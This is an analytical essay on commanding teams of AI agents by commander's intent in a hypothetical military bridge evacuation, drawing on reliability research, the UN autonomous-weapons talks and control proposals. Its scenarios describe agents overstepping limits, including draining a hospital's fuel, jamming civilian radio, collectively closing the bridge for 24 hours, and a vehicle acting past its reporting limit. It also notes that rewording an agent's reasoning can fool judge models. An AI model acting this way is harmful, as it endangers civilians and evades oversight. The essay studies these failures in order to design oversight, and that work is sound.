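An agent that succeeds in nine runs out of ten scores 0.64 for consistency, and one that succeeds in five scores 0. An agent that always fails scores a perfect 1. This is reasonable, because a commander can plan around an agent that can never plan a night convoy more easily than around one that succeeds half the time. The researchers average the scores over all the tasks. They leave harm out of the overall reliability score, because an average would hide a catastrophe that happened once in a hundred runs.

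In a study of 15 models released over 24 months, reliability improved much less than accuracy. The study predates the strongest models of late 2026.

A single round of tests may be enough for a staff to choose between models, but it is a poor guide to whether the chosen model will leave the dispatchers' band alone on a particular night. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), models' overall scores in one round agreed almost perfectly with their scores in another, but only 79 percent of individual tests had the same verdict in all three rounds.

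### The back-brief

Armies can check a person's understanding more quickly with a back-brief, in which a subordinate tells the commander before the operation how he or she means to carry out the mission, as Sherman did in his letter replying to Grant. In the Army, subordinates continue this practice during the operation. As far as possible, they report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it.

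A back-brief exposes misunderstandings because subordinates have to describe their own plans in their own words. An officer who wrongly thinks that the brigade is holding the bridge for a counterattack will talk about keeping the lanes clear for tanks, and the commander will notice. The method can fail, however. The company commanders in Shattuck's study had all briefed their orders back before he changed the situation, and about half of their decisions then differed from what their superiors expected.

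An agent can write a back-brief in seconds, and the Dutch researchers' tool can draw one on a map. But it is unclear how much a good back-brief shows about whether the agent has understood the commander's intent.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a correct explanation is good evidence that a person understands a concept. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define it that way and make the same mistake when writing one. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the usual misunderstandings.

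Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation f as a way of sorting every possible example of a concept into valid and invalid, and f* as the correct interpretation. A minimal set of questions S is a "keystone" if any human interpretation that agrees with f* on S must be f* itself. But a model may have an interpretation that no human would have, and this can agree with f* on every question in S and still be wrong elsewhere. They call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

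"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 percent of the time. After giving a correct definition, a model still failed 40 percent of the time when asked to write an example of the concept, and as often when asked to edit one. It also misclassified a little more than a quarter of the examples it was shown, where guessing would get half wrong. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that it didn't rhyme.

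These results don't transfer directly to a brigade's agents. The seven models tested are now far behind the best. The study also had no human comparison group and relied on the researchers' judgment that people who understood the concepts would not make such errors. That judgment is open to question, because many people can define a sonnet without being able to write a decent one.

Newer work finds a gap on some benchmarks but not on others. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models answer direct questions about another person's mind with how well they apply that understanding. On one benchmark, models scored between 21 and 72 percentage points lower when they had to predict or judge people's behavior. On another the gap was at most 8.5 points, and on a third, one model did better at the applied questions. Some of the lost performance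 can be recovered without a better model. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) examines whether models can use a structure they have just learned from the text in front of them. The best reasoning models did markedly better than most open ones but did not fully solve the task. An agent at the bridge has to do something similar with every fact it first learns from the order.

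So the same back-brief should reassure a commander less when it comes from an agent. Suppose the commander thinks it 70 percent likely that a subordinate has understood, and that anyone who has understood gives a good back-brief 95 percent of the time. If an officer who has misunderstood gives a good one only 20 percent of the time, hearing one raises the commander's confidence to

(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20) ≈ 0.92

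If an agent that has misunderstood still gives a good back-brief 80 percent of the time, the same calculation shows that a good back-brief raises the commander's confidence only from 70 percent to 73. A bad back-brief is informative in either case, and from this agent it would lower the commander's confidence to 37 percent. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for military orders. A brigade should keep asking agents for back-briefs because they catch some misunderstandings with little effort and sometimes reveal a mistake in what the commander wrote.

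### Questions, rehearsals and repeated runs

A back-brief is more useful if the staff asks for decisions as well as a restatement. Before the operation, it could put situations to the agents that the order doesn't mention:

- The trucks have fuel for two more hours, and the nearest diesel belongs to the bus company.
- The jamming agent hears voices on a new band and cannot tell whether they belong to soldiers.
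- Division moves the evacuation to another bridge, and half the drivers haven't heard.
- A message from an unfamiliar sender says that the hospital is empty.

The commander should write down acceptable answers before hearing the agent's, so that a fluent reply doesn't shift the standard. The staff should also ask each agent what else it needs to know. If a jamming agent doesn't ask which band the dispatchers use, the commander learns more about its understanding from that omission than from its summary of the intent.

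A few good answers are not enough to show that an agent has understood. Mancoridis and colleagues tried crediting a model with understanding a concept only if it had also classified several examples correctly, but the models that passed did only modestly better on ten further examples. An agent's answer to a hypothetical question is also only a statement, and may not match what the agent does. The models in Li and colleagues' tests recognized most of their own violations as unethical when asked.

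Rehearsal comes closer to showing how the agent will behave. The staff gives the agent its real instructions and connects its tools to a simulator, and the agent works through the 48 hours. Rabanser and colleagues suggest useful disturbances to add, such as tool timeouts, reordered data fields and reworded instructions. If the fuel agent drains the wrong tank because somebody has swapped two columns in the stock record, the staff can find out before any real diesel is moved.

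An ordinary program can check the simplest results, such as whether the agent transmitted on the dispatchers' band or tried to open the hospital's valve. The staff might use a second model to judge subtler ones. But Richard and colleagues cite a finding that changing an agent's written reasoning, without changing its actions, can raise such a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. Officers should therefore check a sample of the judge's verdicts against what the agent did.

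The staff can then repeat the rehearsal. If an agent fails with probability q in each run, it passes n independent runs with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that it fails in less than 1 percent of runs, the staff needs 299 without a failure, because

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05

A brigade can run 299 fresh copies of an agent through the same two simulated days in parallel overnight, then send an identical copy to the bridge in the morning. An officer could not repeat the two days that many times, and would remember the earlier attempts. In this respect, a commander could know more about an agent than about any human subordinate.

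The 299 successes are evidence only about the situations in the simulator. If its designers gave the dispatch office a radio band that the enemy never uses, the jamming agent will pass every run and still stop the real buses. The staff can reduce this problem by asking a dispatcher and a bus driver to write some of the scenarios, but they can't eliminate it, because commander's intent is meant for situations that nobody has written down.

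Division may also give the brigade only two hours' notice, which leaves time for back-briefs and a dozen questions but not for building a simulation. The commander then has little evidence about training or shared understanding and, by the Army's factors, should grant the agent less freedom. The jamming agent could start with two or three cleared bands and receive more as the operation goes well. Somebody would have to telephone the dispatchers to check whether the agent had jammed their radios, because they couldn't use those radios to report it.

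## Whether following one intent amounts to judging the whole operation

The sixth premise is that agents following one intent together supply the judgment of the whole operation that is lost when an orchestrator splits up a task. This premise could fail even if the other five held, because it concerns the combined effect of many good decisions. It could fail at the bridge even if the rehearsals went well and every agent had the commander's paragraph, understood it, kept to its rules and asked when it should.

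### Coordination, purpose and judgment

An operation can hold together in three senses, which are easy to confuse because in a good human unit they usually come together.

- Coordinated action: the agents stay out of each other's way. The jamming agent keeps off a band while the drones are using it, and tankers reach the bridge when there is a gap in the traffic.
- Action that serves the purpose: what the agents do, taken together, gets the civilians across the river.
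- Judgment about the operation: somebody considers whether it should go on at all, given what it now costs and whether the reasons for starting it still hold.

In an evacuation across a river, a timetable can coordinate traffic perfectly even if it schedules only army trucks and no evacuation buses. Even if full buses cross all night, they may take people somewhere more dangerous than the town they left. Commander's intent mainly helps agents serve the purpose of an operation. It helps less with coordination, which is why the Army directs river crossings tightly, and the commander still decides whether to continue.

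### Eight short closures

The commander's paragraph tells the brigade to keep the bridge fit for buses day and night. No bridge in a war stays open every minute, so suppose the commander adds that short closures are acceptable when the fighting requires them. Eight agents find such a need. One brings artillery across, one brings up ammunition, one has engineers repair a cracked joint, one clears the span so that drones can search it for mines, and the other four have reasons just as good. Each agent works out that three hours is only about 6 percent of 48. They also coordinate, booking separate slots so that the guns don't meet the ammunition trucks halfway across. The bridge is closed for

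8 × 3 = 24

of the 48 hours, and no agent has broken the intent.

The coordination made this worse. If all eight had shared one three-hour window, the buses would have lost three hours. If the agents had picked their times at random, some closures would have overlapped, and the expected loss would have been roughly

48 × (1 − (1 − 3/48)⁸) ≈ 19 hours

If the buses can carry 100 people an hour and 4,000 want to leave, 48 hours is more than enough. In 24 hours the buses can carry only 2,400, leaving 1,600 in the town.

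Clearer wording would not have helped, because every agent would have done the same thing if the commander had written "at most three hours" instead of "short". In another article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli describes a general pattern in which each action of an autonomous system looks permissible but the sequence causes harm, which a control that checks one action at a time cannot detect. At the bridge, the actions are also split among different agents, so no single agent's log shows the problem.

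The staff could use a shared counter that allows four hours of closure in total, with a simple program that refuses any booking beyond that. This takes little effort and works even if an agent has misunderstood everything. But the four hours go to whoever asks first, and the engineers may need two of them at hour 30 to stop the span from collapsing. The staff also has to think of what to count. If eight agents each ask the dispatch office for a seven-minute report every hour, the dispatcher has only four minutes an hour left to dispatch buses, and hardly anyone would have thought to limit those requests with a counter.

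It is safer to measure progress toward the purpose itself. To get 4,000 people out in 48 hours, the buses have to carry about 83 an hour, or 1,000 by hour 12. With the bridge closed half the time, they would have carried only 600. An agent or officer assigned only to watch that number would notice the shortfall, whether it came from closures, radio reports or something no one had imagined. The sixth premise therefore fails as stated, because following one intent doesn't provide a view of the whole operation. It can be partly repaired, since a brigade can assign someone to keep that view.

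### When the intent is wrong

At hour 20 the enemy crosses the river downstream and begins shelling the road on the far side. The town, which everyone expected to become the battlefield, is quiet. Under the commander's written intent, everyone who wants to leave should still be across the river by hour 48. The buses run on time and the evacuation is ahead of schedule, but each bus now takes fifty people into more danger.

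OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to raise concerns, so an agent that reads about the shelling might ask whether the evacuation still makes sense. But its task is to keep up the number it monitors, and that number looks excellent.

People who were never asked to review the operation may do so anyway. A driver comes back with a broken windshield and refuses to make another trip. A captain on the far bank telephones brigade headquarters. It would be wrong to count on this too much, since at Balaclava Lord Lucan questioned his order and then sent the Light Brigade down the valley anyway. Still, with enough people, one of them will probably object. If each of twenty officers independently has a 10 percent chance of challenging a mistaken intent, the chance that at least one does is

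1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If twenty copies of one model all react alike, the chance is still 10 percent. Both figures are extremes, because copies with different tasks read different reports and may react differently, while officers who went to the same school and fear the same colonel are hardly independent. A brigade could learn more by giving twenty officers and twenty copies the same intent and reports that undermine it, then counting how many in each group object.

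Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that reliance on common AI architectures, which they call "algorithmic monoculture", reduces the variety of thinking that armed forces need to recognize novelty, deception and strategic surprise. They are writing about commanders who take advice from AI rather than agents that carry out an intent, but the two problems could occur together. If the model that runs the agents also summarizes reports for the commander, it may omit the shelling for the same reason that the agents overlooked it.

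The commander may not make up for the missing objections either. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted demonstrably wrong automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time. They want military academies to train officers to contest such advice and record their own reasoning. They also warn about political choices that engineers bury in a system's architecture. Synthesized Command and Control would share this risk because it builds intent into the software.

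Uniformity is a drawback even when the model is right to object. If one officer refuses an order, the others can carry on until the commander decides what to do. But if every copy of the model refuses, the brigade loses its jamming, fuel planning and drones at once, perhaps over an order that was lawful and necessary.

The brigade could assign one agent to argue for stopping. It should run on a different supplier's model, read the drivers' own reports instead of the headquarters summary, and send its objections to a person. This would be better than nothing, but commanders will learn to discount an adviser that always objects, and they would find a driver's objection harder to dismiss.

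### Davidovic's argument

Davidovic concludes that when agents merge data and manage battles in lethal operations, even a commander who hears every objection may have little real say in what the agents do.

1. Agents take the initiative. They choose which sensors to use, how much confidence is enough and when to consult a person. Programmers can write a rule about when to ask, but a language model then interprets the rule.
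2. Agents interpret. They decide what conflicting reports mean, in ways that users cannot easily inspect.
3. Agents recast the commander's intent into subgoals and reorder these as the situation changes.
4. Agents' memories alter the background against which they read the intent. They may respond differently to two situations that look identical to an officer, who then can't tell whether the agent knew more or made a mistake.
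5. Together, these abilities transfer two kinds of authority from people to machines: the power to make morally and legally important choices, and the duty to form the beliefs on which those choices rest.
6. People want human judgment in the kill chain for the sake of safety, responsibility, human dignity or stable institutions. Whichever of these they have in mind, human judgment must at least be a key part of what explains and justifies the outcome.
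7. The merging and analysis of data largely determine why a force strikes one target and not another.

Davidovic concludes that when agents do this work, human judgment no longer meets even that minimum. In the bridge example, the commander wants the enemy's guns kept out of range. An agent merges reports from drones and radio receivers and puts a farm building at the top of the target list. An officer looks at three photographs and approves the strike. The choice of that building depends mostly on what the agent searched for, relied on and left out.

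The first four steps would also describe a good human subordinate. Sherman took the initiative, interpreted reports and turned Grant's sentence about Johnston's army into subgoals of his own. Grant's judgment explains only part of what happened in Georgia, and Sherman's explains much of the rest. When an agent takes Sherman's place, no person supplies the judgment that Sherman did. This seems to be the most important difference between commanding people and commanding agents by intent, and it doesn't depend on how well the agent performs.

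The argument is weaker where it shifts from requiring part of an explanation to requiring all of it. The sixth step requires only that human judgment be a key part, but Davidovic later says that neither the developer's nor the commander's intent could "sufficiently explain" an outcome, which is a much higher standard. Davidovic also says that the two main things that determine a strike are the data and the intentions behind the operation, but adds that agents would process both. An intention can still affect the strike after an agent has processed it. A staff could test this by replaying the same hour with a different intent and seeing whether the target list changes as the commander would expect. If the farm building stays at the top whatever the commander writes, Davidovic is right about that system.

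One of three objections Davidovic considers is that people exercise enough judgment when they design and test an agent. Davidovic agrees that a person need not decide every step, but replies that human judgment exercised too far from the outcome no longer serves its purpose, and that agents' changing subgoals and memories put them beyond that limit. Davidovic doesn't say where the limit lies, and calls this one of the most important questions in the debate. Without an answer, the reply gives no way to distinguish an agent with a two-hour task and a list of four permitted targets from one that operates freely for a week.

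Other critics would rely on people to supervise the agents as they work. Davidovic finds it hard to imagine how people could supervise so many fast decisions without using agents to do it. The human supervisors would then be judging whether the monitoring worked instead of whether the building was a gun position. This is a good point about targeting, but some oversight requires no interpretation, as the closure counter and a locked fuel valve show. Davidovic similarly recommends that the system include parts that no language model interprets.

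The remaining objection is that a military officer makes the final decision on each strike. Davidovic answers with an analogy. A police officer tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene and owned the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent person, mainly because of how the police officer selected the evidence. The analogy shows that a signature can be an empty formality, but not that it always is, since most prosecutors work from evidence that the police selected, and some ask for evidence they weren't given. A military officer with time and access to the raw sensor data could do the same, but one who has to approve forty strikes in an hour has only 90 seconds for each.

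Davidovic thinks a ban on such agents is unrealistic, and therefore advises governments to stop treating human judgment as the main safeguard where it has no real effect, and to develop better tests and controls. Where governments do want human judgment, Davidovic advises them to limit how far it may be from the outcome, with the limit depending on why they want it.

### Command in place of control

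Those on the opposing side accept that agents will take initiative and interpret orders, and see this as a reason to command them. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Adam Hepworth and three colleagues from Australia criticize "meaningful human control", a phrase that dominated the debate over autonomous weapons for years. They define such control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. They object that a constant radio link gives the enemy something to attack, that waiting for a person gives up the advantage of speed, and that it makes little sense to build an autonomous system and then deny it autonomy.

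Under meaningful human command, the commander decides the mission's purpose, intended result and acceptable risk. Machines work out the rest within limits that testers have certified, and they may split up their task and pass parts to other machines. Accountability rests on the existing chain of command and on unit-level controls. The paper argues that autonomous weapons don't create a gap in responsibility, because people always make the decisions that lead up to their use. The term "meaningful human command" comes from earlier work by Devitt, whose version lists in advance what a system may do in various situations, much like the advance directives that patients write in case they later can't speak for themselves.

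Hepworth and his colleagues revise a 2020 assessment by Robert Bunker of which principles of mission command apply to machines:

| Principle | Bunker | *Meaningful Human Command* |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, in the sense that the commander can rely on how the machine works |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
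| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set limits |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

The revision is based on recent progress in AI, a review of the literature and a fictional story. In the story, a soldier lies unconscious after an attack, and headquarters refuses to send a helicopter because of enemy missiles. The commander tells an uncrewed ground vehicle to take the soldier to surgery. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered track and a steep, well-hidden path. The commander picks the track and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed and to report if a detour adds more than 5 percent to the journey. The vehicle gives a back-brief and leaves.

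Dust on the track makes the vehicle easier to spot, so it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 percent. Then a fallen tree blocks the way. The only suitable detour would add 7 percent, and the vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves, and the soldier reaches the hospital alive.

The story is a good answer to Davidovic's broadest claims. The commander chose the route, ranked the priorities and set the limit, so human judgment explains much of what happened. But this commander had only one vehicle, one patient and three routes to compare. If eight vehicles made the same journey, each could keep its own exposure moderate while together they wore a track that led the enemy to the hospital.

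The detour is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a writer can choose an ending in which the machine was right. The vehicle passed its reporting limit and went on without an answer, which the paper presents as mission command working as it should. That was sensible in this case because a few minutes mattered less than a life, but the agent that drains the hospital's fuel tank at hour 40 reasons in the same way.

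The paper says almost nothing about the sixth premise itself. NATO's list of principles includes "unity of effort", which is close to what the bridge lost during the eight closures. Neither Bunker nor the revised table assesses unity of effort, and the paper says research on working with robots has barely addressed it. The paper also acknowledges that nobody has defined or measured what a machine understands, so its "yes" for shared understanding is more a proposal than a finding.

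### Responsibility and the official standards

The U.S. Army's rule that commanders may delegate authority but not responsibility makes the commander answerable for an operation, but it doesn't help the commander understand what the agents are doing. Human subordinates also answer for how they use their authority. An agent can't, so its share of responsibility falls on the commander and on the people who built, tested and approved it. Davidovic and *Meaningful Human Command* may both be right about the result, because an inquiry will always be able to identify the commander who gave the order but may still have trouble saying what that commander did wrong.

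International standards address this through human judgment, though only for weapons. Governments discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) there spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), dated December 18, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law, and stated that nobody can transfer responsibility or accountability to machines. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the statement on responsibility in March and added that chains of command must always be human.

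The text became weaker before the experts adopted it. In August the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) commented on a July draft that required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It saw these requirements as helping to put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia then forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement that people review targets selected by AI. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) reports that diplomats from the two countries deleted the words "predictable and reliable" during the last 15 hours of talks. Both accounts rely on the Post's anonymous sources, but Austria's delegate also complained publicly of deleted paragraphs and last-minute changes by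 a few delegations.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4. The group's chair describes the requirement as "control and human judgment" in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. In that word order, "human" need not apply to "control". Türkiye's delegate said just before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. On Türkiye's reading, the report also permits autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". That comes close to accepting command by intent, although parameters are usually more exact than a commander's statement of purpose.

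In November, the convention's members failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that "negotiate" became "elaborate" at about 3:30 a.m., after Russia objected. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the experts now have until the end of 2028 to write an instrument, and governments will decide only afterward whether it will be binding.

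The American standard is older and looser. Directive 3000.09, as Oktenli summarizes it, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording doesn't define how much judgment is appropriate or require a person to approve each strike.

None of this covers most of what went wrong at the bridge. The UN definition applies to systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a person's intervention. Drones that hunt the enemy's guns can do that, but a fuel agent or a program that books closures can't. The chair explained that a system still falls under the definition if people give it a category of targets and it picks the individual objects. The phrase "the enemy's guns" in the commander's paragraph describes such a category.

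### What the commander would still have to do

For those drones, one can compare the commander's paragraph with the measures in the December text. Later drafts superseded that text, and it never bound anyone, but it gives a fairly detailed idea of what human judgment might involve.

| Measure | What the paragraph supplies | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A person assesses the legal obligations | Nothing | Review the targets with a lawyer, and again when the plan changes |
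| Those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting targets, time, area and the number of engagements | The 48 hours and, roughly, the area | Specify the targets and a maximum number of strikes |
| The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a person | Very little, since an intent invites agents to change their methods | List what no agent may change |
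| Somebody can deactivate the system in time | Nothing | Test the switch, and decide what happens if the link fails |
| A responsible chain of command | The commander's own place in it | Name the officer responsible for each agent |

Issuing an intent would therefore not be enough by itself to meet the December text. It might satisfy Directive 3000.09 if the commander had also studied the rehearsals, set limits on targets and kept the means to stop the drones, because all of that is judgment over the use of force. A commander who had only written the intent would find it hard to claim any judgment about the farm building.

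The table still doesn't cover the eight closures or the shelling on the far bank. For the closures, the commander has to limit the total and have a person count the passengers, so that the count doesn't come from the agents it is meant to check. Because of the shelling, the commander also has to decide again whether the evacuation should continue, which is easy to put off while every report is good.

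The commander could force the decision by issuing the intent for 12 hours at a time and renewing it only after speaking to someone who has just been on the road. If the commander is dead or out of reach when it expires, the drones stop attacking and the agents stop booking closures. The buses can keep running, because each has a driver who can see the road and turn around.
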